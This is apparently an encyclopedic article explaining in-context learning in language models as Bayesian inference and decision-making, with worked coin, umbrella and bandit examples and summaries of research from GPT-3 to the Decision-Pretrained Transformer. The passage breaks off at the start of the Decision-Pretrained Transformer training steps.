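# In-context learning as Bayesian inference and decision-making in large language models

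## Language models, prompts and Bayes' rule

In-context learning occurs when a language model improves at a task by using examples or feedback in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if a user types three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually translate the fourth, even though the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Since 2021, one explanation has been that the model performs Bayesian inference. On this account, it behaves as if it started with probabilities for the tasks a text might contain, updated them using the examples, and based its predictions on the result. Other researchers think that the behaviour violates the rules of probability, or that a quite different procedure produces it. The dispute is partly about the evidence and partly about what calling a model "Bayesian" implies.

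### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Most current models are transformers, neural networks in which the calculation at each position can use information from all earlier positions. A network's output for a given text depends on its weights, which number in the billions for large models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the network on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability it gives to the actual next token.

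Pretraining minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2, about 6.6 bits for 1/100, and infinite for zero, so the penalty for confident error is severe.

Nothing in this procedure explicitly involves learning from examples, which is why the results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) attracted so much attention. At the time, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples and so changing its weights. Brown's team, at OpenAI, left the weights of their model GPT-3 unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and could take in 2,048 tokens at once, typically enough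 for 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit. On a simpler task, removing stray symbols from a word, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and rose more steeply in larger models.

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether these gains came from GPT-3 learning the task from scratch on reading the prompt or recognising a task it had already learned in pretraining. They suspected that the answer varied by task. GPT-3 seemed to learn to unscramble words from the prompt, while its ability to translate must have come from pretraining. They also noted that its sample efficiency, which is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, differed between the two stages. GPT-3 needed few examples within a prompt, somewhat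 as people do, but in pretraining it had seen far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

### Latent tasks and Bayes' rule

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that contains the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", although many other continuations would have been true of Curie and the word "nationality" never appears in the prompt. The latent task, which the model has to infer, is the unobserved rule, concept or parameter that generated the examples. Here it is the pairing of a name with a nationality. According to a Stanford AI Lab article on this work, the examples help the model to "locate" a concept that it acquired in pretraining.

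Bayes' rule describes how to do the locating with probabilities. The prior is the probability given to each possible latent task before seeing the examples. The likelihood of a task is the probability that the task would have produced exactly these examples. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each task after seeing the examples:

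P(task | examples) = P(examples | task) × P(task) / P(examples)

A prediction then takes one more step. The posterior predictive is the probability of the next observation, averaged over latent tasks with posterior weights:

P(next | examples) = Σ P(next | task, examples) × P(task | examples), summed over tasks

A coin example, like the one in Rasmussen's lecture notes *Discrete Binary Distributions* (2016), makes this concrete. Four tosses come up heads, heads, tails, heads. The raw frequency of heads is 3/4, so a learner who relies on raw frequencies predicts heads with that probability. For a Bayesian, the latent task is the coin's unknown chance of heads, f. Under a uniform prior, every value of f between 0 and 1 starts out equally plausible. The likelihood of the four tosses is f × f × (1 − f) × f, or f³(1 − f). (The order of the tosses doesn't affect this number, a property called exchangeability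 that becomes important later.) Rescaled to integrate to 1, the posterior density is 20f³(1 − f). It peaks at 3/4 but leaves considerable probability on lower values, and its mean, which is the predicted chance of heads, is 4/6.

After M heads and N tails, a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next flip is heads. This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt prove in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*. The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the count.

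Why prefer 4/6 to the frequency actually observed? KL divergence gives a way to price the difference. It is the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution, q, when another, p, is true:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)], summed over outcomes y

If the coin's true chance of heads is 3/4, the Bayesian prediction of 4/6 adds an average loss of 0.02 bits per toss. If the coin is fair, the Bayesian prediction adds 0.08 bits and the raw frequency of 3/4 adds 0.21, so the Bayesian's advantage in this case is larger than its disadvantage in the first. The difference is greater after a single toss that lands heads. Raw frequency then gives heads a probability of 1, which makes the loss infinite at the first tails, while the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3.

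All of this depends on the prior. Rasmussen also considers a learner who starts as though two heads and two tails had already come up. After heads, heads, tails, heads, this learner predicts heads with probability 6/10. If the coin has heads on both sides, the learner with the uniform prior needs 8 tosses to reach a 90% prediction of heads, while the other needs 24, three times as many, even though both are perfectly Bayesian. The second learner does better with a fair coin. Sample efficiency therefore depends both on correct updating and on how well the prior fits the tasks the learner meets.

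Another of Rasmussen's examples is closer to the situation of a language model, which has to handle different kinds of task as well as different settings of the same task. A coin is either fair, with prior probability 0.8, or bent, in which case any bias is equally likely. After two heads in ten tosses, the posterior probability that the coin is fair drops to about 2/3. The next toss gives heads with probability 1/2 if the coin is fair and 3/12 if it is bent. Averaging these by their posterior weights gives the posterior predictive probability of heads, about 5/12. A learner that used only the more probable hypothesis would instead predict 1/2. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises both possibilities for language models, which might average over latent tasks or select one.

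### What a decision adds

Beliefs alone don't determine which action to take. To decide whether to take an umbrella, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 also needs a utility for each outcome, a number that measures how good the outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the action. According to the standard theory of rational choice, one should take the action with the highest expected utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, staying dry with an umbrella to carry has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the rational choice.

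If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference and the chance of rain stay the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The choice of action depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which can't be determined by forecasting, however accurate.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that requires a language model to do both inference and decision-making. A simulated user picks one of three flights in each of five rounds, and the model must recommend a flight before each pick. The latent task is the set of weights the user puts on departure time, duration, number of stops and price. An ideal assistant updates its probabilities for those weights after every pick, calculates each flight's expected utility, and recommends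 the flight with the highest.

### Three claims under one name

Calling a language model Bayesian can mean that the ideal solution to its training problem is Bayesian, that its outputs match those of a Bayesian, or that its internal computation represents beliefs and updates them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) draws related distinctions from the neuroscientist David Marr. He distinguished the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, the algorithm that approximates that solution, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm.

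If the tasks in pretraining come from some prior, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian one for that prior (the proof is in the next section). This mathematical result describes the best possible predictor and does not establish how close a particular network comes to it with finite training and a finite number of weights. Ku and colleagues report that when researchers asked GPT-4, a successor of GPT-3, for the probabilities of logically related events, the answers systematically violated identities such as P(A) + P(not A) = 1. These probabilities were written out in the model's answers and may differ from the ones it assigns to tokens. The result therefore does not settle whether GPT-4's in-context predictions are Bayesian, but it does show that Bayesian behaviour cannot be inferred from the training objective alone.

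Supporting the claim about outputs requires comparing a model's predictions with a Bayesian calculation on the same data. *Universal priors* (2026) does this for a statistical estimation problem where the exact Bayesian answer is computable, and finds that the trained transformer comes remarkably close to it. A low average loss is weaker evidence, because two predictors can have nearly the same average loss and still disagree badly in rare contexts. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns against inferring Bayesian behaviour from average loss alone. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) examines how a model's answers shift when the experimenters change the conditions, on the grounds that a good fit to a Bayesian formula in one fixed condition is not enough.

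Even a perfect match between a model's predictions and the Bayesian's would not show how the model computes them. A pocket calculator that adds one to the number of heads, adds two to the number of tosses and divides will match the Bayesian's prediction for every coin, yet it contains no distribution over biases. The two counts are arguably the posterior in compressed form, since the posterior can be recovered from them, so it is hard to specify what would count as an internal belief. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) gives a sharper example, in which two systems share a prior, update identically and output the same posterior whenever queried, but only one uses it to act. Both must classify inputs under a rule that either keeps each label or flips it. The system that uses its posterior classifies perfectly, while the other always keeps the label and fails whenever the rule is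 to flip.

Choices are even less informative about beliefs than reports are. With the first set of umbrella utilities, anyone who puts the chance of rain above 1/2 takes the umbrella, so we can't tell from the choice whether their belief is 0.6 or 0.9. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that many beliefs lead to the same choice, so they test separately whether a model acts as a Bayesian would, whether its internal states encode the right beliefs, whether those beliefs cause its actions, and whether it uses expected utility to turn beliefs into choices.

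The main views of in-context learning conflict less than their names suggest, because they often address different claims. For example, a network might run an ordinary regression algorithm and still give nearly Bayesian outputs. The view that models are Bayesian by training starts from Xie and colleagues. On this view, predicting text well requires inferring what lies behind it, and in-context learning is the same inference applied to a prompt. Another view is that in-context learning is incoherent, because models' predictions break conditions that every Bayesian predictor must satisfy. Its main source is *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024). Those who consider models close enough to Bayesian can point to experiments by Reuter and colleagues, described in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), in which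 suitably trained transformers often matched or approached full Bayesian calculations. A further view is that models run some other algorithm, such as gradient descent or ridge regression, on the examples in the prompt. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) survey several versions of this view in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*.

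## The case that training to predict text produces Bayesian inference

The view that training makes models Bayesian rests on the result that the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian one whose prior is the distribution of training tasks. Pretraining adjusts the weights towards whatever predicts best, so on this view nobody has to build Bayes' rule into the network.

### Why the best predictor is a Bayesian one

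A bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each training sequence records the tosses of a single coin drawn at random from the bag, with no label for its kind. Out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 begin with heads, 450 from the first kind of coin and 50 from the second. Heads comes next in about 405 of the 450 and 5 of the 50, which makes 410 of the 500, or 82%. A network that fits these frequencies will predict heads with probability 0.82 after a first head. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because one head raises the probability of the first kind from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of a second head is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

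*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a DeepMind paper by Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), calls such data "Bayes-filtered". The paper is about meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Among training sequences with the same beginning, each task occurs in proportion to its posterior probability given that beginning. The frequencies of what comes next therefore already follow the posterior predictive distribution, and the network only has to fit them.

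The general proof takes a few lines. Write P(θ) for the prior probability of task θ and x for a whole sequence. Averaged over tasks, sequences occur with probability

P(x) = Σ P(θ) × P(x | θ), summed over tasks θ

Now take any predictor q, and let q(x) be the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens of x. The log loss depends on the sequence but not on the task behind it, so the expected loss of q is

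L(q) = −Σ P(x) log q(x), summed over sequences x

Subtracting the loss of the mixture P itself leaves

L(q) − L(P) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/q(x)] = KL(P ‖ q)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the mixture is the single best predictor, and every other predictor has a higher expected loss, by exactly its KL divergence from the mixture.

It remains to work out what the mixture predicts one token at a time. Dividing the probability of the longer sequence by that of the shorter one gives

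P(next | past) = Σ P(next | θ, past) × P(past | θ) × P(θ) / P(past) = Σ P(next | θ, past) × P(θ | past)

which is the posterior predictive. The mixture looks like a fixed average, with weights that never change, but its token-by-token predictions use weights that every new token updates.

The penalty KL(P ‖ q) also splits into one term for each position in the sequence. Each term is the divergence between the posterior predictive and q's prediction, averaged over the pasts that occur in training. In the example with two kinds of coin, suppose the first toss is heads. A predictor that ignores this and gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the second toss has a divergence of 0.32 bits at that toss. One that assumes the coin is the more probable kind, and so gives heads a probability of 0.9, has a divergence of 0.04 bits. Because the average weights each past by how often it occurs, a predictor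 can be badly wrong after a very rare past and add almost nothing to the penalty. Several of the experiments below depend on this.

A Bayesian of this kind also learns quickly. The sum that defines P(x) includes a term for the true task θ*, so P(x) is at least P(θ*) × P(x | θ*). Taking negative logarithms of both sides, we find that the Bayesian's total loss is at most −log P(θ*) higher than that of a predictor that knew the task from the start. For a task with prior probability 1/1,000, that is about 10 bits over the entire sequence, whatever its length, so the average extra loss per token shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

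What a network learns depends on the loss. *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that a network trained to minimise squared error learns only the mean of the posterior predictive, not the full distribution. The architecture matters less. Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, prove a similar result for networks that carry a running summary of the text instead of accessing all earlier positions as a transformer does. They train on squared error, so their optimum is the posterior mean. The network does need memory, though. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, prove that a model whose predictions ignore the past cannot in general match the mixture, no matter how large it is.

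### Networks trained on a known prior

According to Genewein and colleagues, an actual network behaves like this ideal predictor only if some setting of its weights implements the Bayesian predictor and training finds that setting. The proof establishes neither condition. To check them, experimenters have to choose a prior for which they can calculate the correct predictions.

Ortega and colleagues trained a very small LSTM, a network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, on sequences of ten tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The ideal predictor for this task is Laplace's rule of succession, which needs only the number of heads and the number of tails so far. When the researchers plotted the network's memory in two dimensions, its states formed a lattice much like the grid of possible counts, where heads followed by tails leads to the same point as tails followed by heads.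 Training had compressed the past tosses into something close to these two counts. However, minimising log loss doesn't require the memory to be organised this way, and the researchers note that runs from different starting weights can organise it differently.

Genewein's team made the problem much harder by switching to a coin with a new bias at unmarked moments in the sequence, much as a document can change topic without warning. A Bayesian predictor must consider every possible placing of the switches, and the number of placings doubles with each toss. Exact methods that run in reasonable time exist only for certain priors over the switches. The researchers trained transformers, LSTMs and simpler networks on data from two of these priors. On 10,000 new sequences of 256 tosses, they measured how much each network's loss exceeded that of a predictor told the current bias. For one prior,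 every network in every training run matched the exact Bayesian method almost perfectly. For the other, the best runs of every architecture came close, though the simplest network did slightly worse.

The networks learned the assumptions built into their training prior. When the switches followed a different pattern at test time, networks trained on the first of these priors did about as well as the exact method for that prior, which was no longer optimal. On sequences longer than those in training, up to 4,096 tosses, all the networks fell further behind the exact method. A program that applied Bayes' rule step by step would not have this problem. The networks had learned an approximation that is accurate over the range of training. The literature calls this amortised inference, because training does the computation for updating in advance.

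The clearest positive case uses transformers and a prior that the researcher chooses. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prior-data fitted network. Researchers repeatedly draw a new task from the prior, draw a small dataset from that task, hide some of the outputs, and train the transformer by log loss to predict them from the rest. The paper shows that the identity above holds in this setting, so the training loss equals the expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive, plus a constant. The network also has no positional encodings, so the order of the examples cannot affect its predictions.

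They first tested the network on a Gaussian process, a prior over curves whose posterior predictive can be computed exactly. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and its log loss closely matched the exact value for datasets of up to 2,000 examples. They then made the smoothness and scale of the curves uncertain too, which leaves no exact formula. The network came closer to the true posterior predictive than two standard approximations did, and ran more than 200 times faster than either. They also applied a network trained only on artificial data to about twenty small real-world tables, with 30 labelled rows each. On average it ranked ahead of XGBoost, a widely used method for such tables, and its predicted probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies.

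The transformer's results might only resemble the Bayesian answer on easy problems. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, think the earlier evidence was weaker than its reputation suggests. It came from problems with few variables and small datasets, and the conventional sampling method used as the reference did worse than the network being tested. They built a more realistic prior over tables and used far more computation for the reference, which then narrowly outperformed the network.

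They then examined the remaining error. The part that comes from training on a finite number of datasets fell 30- to 50-fold as that number grew, roughly as theory predicts. Another part shrank much less. Two networks trained separately on the same prior still disagreed about the most probable answer for some test inputs. For one type of network, the disagreement rate fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% over the larger training sets, and a sixfold increase in size lowered it from 7.5% to 5.9%. The differences were concentrated on a small share of inputs, which Hülskamp's team think are rare under the prior. We would expect this from the derivation, because errors in rare contexts add little to the average loss, so training does little to remove them.

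Other work examines what a network of limited size can do. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) gives explicit weights with which a transformer computes the posterior predictive of a Gaussian process. Its layers improve an estimate of the mean and variance step by step, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The method is a form of gradient descent, one of the supposed rivals to the Bayesian account. The construction settles the first of Genewein's conditions for that problem but not the second, since training may not find these weights. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond prediction, with transformers that sample from the posterior over the latent variables. The samples are similar in quality to those from established methods.

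The range of problems is still narrow. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small networks reproduce exact posteriors when the task is to track a changing quantity or to eliminate hypotheses one by one, but it explicitly excludes general Bayesian model selection from this finding. Even so, the experiments with known priors counter the objection that Bayesian behaviour is too much to expect from ordinary training on log loss.

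### From documents to prompts

A prior-data fitted network receives the same kind of input in use as in training, but a language model given a prompt made of separate examples does not, because almost no document resembles such a prompt. To continue the example of names and nationalities, a nationality in a biography is usually followed by an occupation, whereas in the prompt "German" is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". The derivation implies good predictions on average over training sequences, which gives no guarantee for an input this improbable.

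Xie and colleagues aim to prove that in-context learning can work despite the mismatch. They model each document with a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits a token at each step. A latent concept, drawn from a prior, sets the probabilities of those changes for the whole document. A prompt consists of several examples generated independently under one shared concept and separated by a delimiter such as a line break.

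Each example carries evidence about the shared concept. Each join between examples adds noise, because the jump was improbable under every concept and may happen to be less improbable under a wrong one. Xie's team require the evidence to outweigh the noise. For every rival concept θ, and examples k tokens long, the condition is

KL₁(θ* ‖ θ) + KL₂(θ* ‖ θ) + … + KLₖ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε(start) + ε(delimiter)

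Each term on the left is the expected divergence, at one position in the example, between the next-token probabilities in the prompt and those under the rival. The two terms on the right bound how far the start of an example and the delimiter can shift the odds toward the rival. If the condition holds, the true concept θ* is "distinguishable", and each further example multiplies the odds against every rival by a roughly constant factor. With a net gain of one bit per example, ten examples reduce a rival's odds by a factor of 1,024. As the number of examples goes to infinity, only the true concept retains any weight. The model's most probable output is then the right one, and its error rate is the lowest any predictor could achieve.

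When some rival concepts are too similar to the true one to meet the condition, a second theorem bounds the resulting error. Concepts that are hard to tell apart also make similar predictions, so confusing them adds little error. Under a further smoothness assumption, the extra error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of each example. This account therefore differs from ordinary supervised learning in that the words of the inputs help the model identify the task, not just the pairing of inputs with outputs.

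The theorems assume that the language model fits its pretraining distribution exactly, that the prior covers the concept behind the prompt, and that the number of examples goes to infinity. Their conclusion concerns only which output is most probable, so the probabilities themselves could be wrong. Genewein and colleagues consider the meta-learning argument more general, since it needs neither delimiters nor a posterior that settles on a single concept. However, that argument does not solve the problem of strange prompts, which Xie's work addresses.

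To test whether trained networks behave as the theorems suggest, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, GINC. It has five concepts, each a hidden Markov model, and 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. Transformers and LSTMs trained on it performed better when prompts contained more examples, up to 64, and when the examples were longer. These gains depended on the structure of the training data. Examples did not help a transformer trained on documents from a single concept, or one trained on random sequences that included every possible transition between tokens. In-context learning also failed for prompts built from concepts absent from training, as one would expect if the model locates tasks it has already learned.

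Other GINC results fit the theory less neatly. They suggest that models with equal loss on documents can differ in how well they answer prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers of 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on held-out documents, but the larger one answered 84.7% of prompts correctly and the smaller 81.2%. This is weak evidence on its own, because the margins of error overlap and the difference vanished at the largest vocabulary. The LSTM result is stronger evidence. The LSTM answered 95.8% of prompts correctly, although its loss was slightly worse than that of either transformer and it had about a quarter as many weights as the larger one. These results are compatible with the derivation, because prompts are among the rare contexts that hardly affect the loss.

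The order of the examples also affected accuracy. Xie's team took ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each. Accuracy varied by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. In a variant of the dataset with more predictable transitions, prompts with a few examples did worse than prompts with none, but accuracy recovered as the number of examples grew. The researchers guess that the unfamiliar format initially interferes with the model's predictions. GPT-3 was known to show similar effects, and the researchers count their appearance in GINC in the dataset's favour. It is less clear whether the effects support Bayesian inference. An exact Bayesian predictor with this prior would treat the prompt as one continuous document, so order could make some difference to its predictions too. Xie's team did not compare their networks with an exact Bayesian predictor, which Genewein's team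 did, so the experiment can't show how much of these effects the prior implies and how much comes from the networks' own errors.

### From synthetic priors to language models

For real language models the evidence is more indirect. The Stanford AI Lab article describes experiments by Min and colleagues on 12 models, the largest of them GPT-3, and 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones from the same set barely reduced accuracy, which stayed well above its level without examples. An ordinary learning algorithm would fail if trained on such labels. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences, or the labels with random English words, reduced accuracy by up to 16 percentage points. According to the article, the topic, the format and the set of labels are enough to identify a task whose correct mapping the model already knows from pretraining.

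The article also reports contrary evidence from a test by Rong, in which GPT-3 learned an invented classification almost perfectly. The label for sports was "animal", and the label for vegetables was "sport". The model must have used the pairing of inputs with labels, and the task is very unlikely to have occurred in pretraining. The article suggests that a concept may have parts, so that a model could combine a familiar classification with a general operation such as swapping labels. This may be right, but the Bayesian account would then be compatible with both results, and it can't predict either one until someone specifies the prior.

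This is the weakest point of the argument as applied to text. Any distribution over documents counts as a mixture if a mixture can have a single component. The mathematics then shows only that the best predictor of text is the actual distribution of text, which is a truism. The Bayesian account needs the further claim that documents come from a large stock of recurring latent tasks and that prompts draw on the same stock. The article presents this as a hypothesis. It is a reasonable one, because sentences in a document share a topic and a format, and a page of questions and answers keeps alternating between the two. But nobody has written down the prior for real text, and Genewein and colleagues give the lack of a computable optimum as the main obstacle to extending their comparison to real-world data.

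Ortega and colleagues argue that a stream of data can contain tasks even if nobody put them there. A predictor with limited memory has finitely many memory states, so if it reads one endless stream, it must return to at least one of those states again and again. These returns divide the stream into stretches. The predictor starts each stretch in the same memory state, but the source may be in a different hidden condition each time. The stretches therefore act as training sequences, and the source's hidden condition at the start of each one acts as the latent task. Meta-learning can arise this way without being designed. The researchers acknowledge that this makes it hard to control what the system learns to infer. The argument shows that some division into tasks exists, but not that it resembles the division into translation, classification and so on that a user has in mind.

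Even a model that matched the posterior predictive for its training text perfectly would be optimal only if tasks occurred as often in use as in training. Hülskamp and colleagues show that when the mix of tasks changes, the best predictor becomes the posterior predictive for the new mix, and the model's excess loss is its divergence from that predictor. If the original prior gives a task no probability, it defines no posterior predictive for that task, so there is no Bayesian answer to match. A network may still do well on such a task, but that would be due to how networks generalise. The variety of tasks in training affects which of these situations a model is in, and so which prior it effectively uses.

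Finally, most people use models that developers have trained further after pretraining, first on instructions with good answers and then often on rewards for outputs that a person or a program judges to be good. The first of these stages usually still minimises log loss, so the derivation applies to it, but with a new collection of tasks and therefore a new prior. Training on rewards replaces log loss with expected reward, which Ortega and colleagues treat separately, in their account of action. Suppose a grader gives one point for correctly naming the next toss of the coin that has just landed heads. The policy with the highest expected reward is to answer "heads" with probability 1. The log loss of that answer would be infinite the first time tails came up, but its average reward is 0.82 points, the most that any policy can get. Unless some penalty keeps the model close to its earlier predictions,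 reward training can therefore push its output probabilities away from the posterior predictive, even if the network still computes the 0.82 probability of heads internally.

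## The case that the same training can produce Bayesian decisions

A sequence predictor can make decisions when some of the symbols it predicts are actions. If a network has learned from records in which actions alternate with their results, we can use its predictions to choose an action, carry the action out, add the result to the record and run the network again. How good the choices are depends on what the network learned to predict. Training it to predict an expert's actions produces one kind of Bayesian decision-maker, and training it to collect reward produces another.

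### Three ways to choose an arm

The standard test problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player faces several arms, each with its own chance of paying out, and in each round pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. The player has to balance using what they already know against gathering information that may improve later choices (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*). How well they do this is measured by regret, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. A player stuck on a worse arm adds the same expected regret every round, while one who learns adds less and less.

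In an example game with two arms and two pulls, arm A pays one point with probability 0.55, which the player knows. Arm B pays one point with an unknown probability, for which the player has a uniform prior.

A greedy player maximises the expected reward of the next pull. B's expected reward is 0.5, so the player picks A. The player learns nothing about B from that pull, so they pick A again and expect 1.10 points in total.

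Bayes-optimal planning maximises the expected total over all remaining pulls, allowing for what each pull will reveal. If B pays on the first pull, Laplace's rule raises its chance of paying again to 2/3, and the player stays with it. If B fails, its chance drops to 1/3 and the player switches to A. The expected totals are

B first: 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

A first: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10

so the planner starts with B. It gives up 0.05 points on the first pull and gains 0.058 on the second. The margin is thin: if A paid with probability 0.56, the planner would start with A. With more pulls to come, information about B would be worth more.

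Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, draws one value for B's chance of paying from the posterior and acts as if that value were true. Under the uniform prior, the draw exceeds 0.55 in 45% of cases, and the player then picks B. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also calls the method "probability matching", because it chooses each action with the probability that the action is best. When the posterior is uncertain, the choices vary, so the player explores without calculating the value of information.

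Over two pulls, posterior sampling earns an expected 1.074 points, less than even the greedy player, partly because it still explores on the last pull, when information is no longer useful. Over a long game, posterior sampling does better because it settles on the better arm, while the greedy player never tries B and keeps losing about 0.10 points per pull on average. Planning would do at least as well as either, but it is rarely feasible because it has to consider every sequence of future results. *Reinforcement Learning* presents Thompson sampling as a common approximation to planning.

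### Learning from an expert or from reward

Ortega and colleagues devote the second half of their 2019 paper to decisions, and give a training recipe for each kind of Bayesian player. For posterior sampling, each training run draws a hidden task. The network picks an action, the environment responds, and an expert who knows the task supplies the action that they would have taken. The network is then trained by log loss to predict the expert's action. It never sees the task, so the best it can do is to average over tasks:

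P(action | history) = Σ P(expert's action | task, history) × P(task | history), summed over tasks

This is the posterior predictive again, with the expert's action in place of the next token. If the expert always takes the best action, the formula gives the probability that each action is best, and sampling from those probabilities is posterior sampling. In the two-arm game, B is the better arm in 45% of tasks, so the expert names B 45% of the time before any pulls, and the network learns to predict 0.45. The expert names B in about 70% of histories in which B has paid once, and in about 20% of those in which it has failed once. The expert already knows the task and has no reason to explore, so the network explores only because the history leaves the expert's action uncertain.

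A network can be trained to plan Bayes-optimally without an expert by maximising its total reward over tasks drawn from the prior, because the Bayes-optimal policy is by definition the one with the highest average total reward across those tasks. In the version Ortega's team describe, the network estimates how much reward will follow each action. After each step, training moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next action. The network chooses almost at random at first, then gradually favours the actions with the highest estimates.

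The shift has to be slow because the value of exploring depends on what the network does afterwards. A network that chooses its second pull at random earns an average of 1.025 points if it starts with B and 1.075 if it starts with A. Starting with B earns more only once the network has learned to stay after a win and switch after a loss. Ortega's team therefore consider this policy much harder to learn than posterior sampling.

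Small networks can nevertheless learn it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs to maximise reward on bandits with two arms and 20 pulls. The exact optimum for these problems uses Gittins indices, which score each arm by the guaranteed payoff that a planner would find equally attractive. The trained networks earned virtually the same reward as the optimum. The researchers could also translate the networks' memory states into those of the optimal player, and vice versa, while roughly preserving the behaviour. Because several policies can be optimal, they compared rewards rather than individual choices, so they would have missed any deviation that did not reduce reward.

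### A model's own actions are not evidence

Imitating an expert from recordings is riskier than either recipe. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the risk with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on recordings that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside, which is always the prize. The model predicts the expert's recordings flawlessly, and when the expert opens box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random but makes the same inference, so it assigns probability 1 to a prize in whichever box it picked. The correct probability is 1/2, because a random choice carries no information about where the prize is.

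The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, that is, as choices imposed from outside, which say nothing about the hidden facts that would have guided an expert. The two ways of updating differ by one factor (∝ means "equal after rescaling"):

as evidence: P(task | action, result) ∝ P(task) × P(action | task) × P(result | task, action)

as intervention: P(task | do(action), result) ∝ P(task) × P(result | task, action)

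The result of an action still counts as evidence in both. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) compare this to a statistician who draws a simulated data point from her own model. She would not update the model on that point, but she should update it on any response to the point from the source she is studying.

A bandit problem from the 2021 paper shows how much the extra factor matters. One of five arms pays with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it counts its own pull as evidence, the weight for arm 3 being best is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, against 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for each of the others. The probability that arm 3 is best then rises from 1/5 to 1/3, even though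 the arm has just failed to pay. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to 1/13.

Ortega and colleagues ran three simulated games of 20 rounds with each method. In one game where the model counted its own pulls as evidence, it pulled an inferior arm 19 times and won five times. It also favoured a wrong arm in another game. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it explored more and moved towards the best arm. Three games per method are weak evidence, but the calculation explains the pattern.

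The 2019 recipe avoids this error because the actions in its histories come from the network, which isn't given the task's identity. Recordings of an expert can't be used in the same way, because they don't show what would have happened if the network's action had differed from the expert's. Ortega's team conclude that demonstrations alone, however many, are in general not enough to learn to imitate an expert who has hidden information.

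### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, turned the expert recipe into a practical method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. In their simplest experiment the tasks are bandits with five arms, whose average payoffs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training takes four steps:

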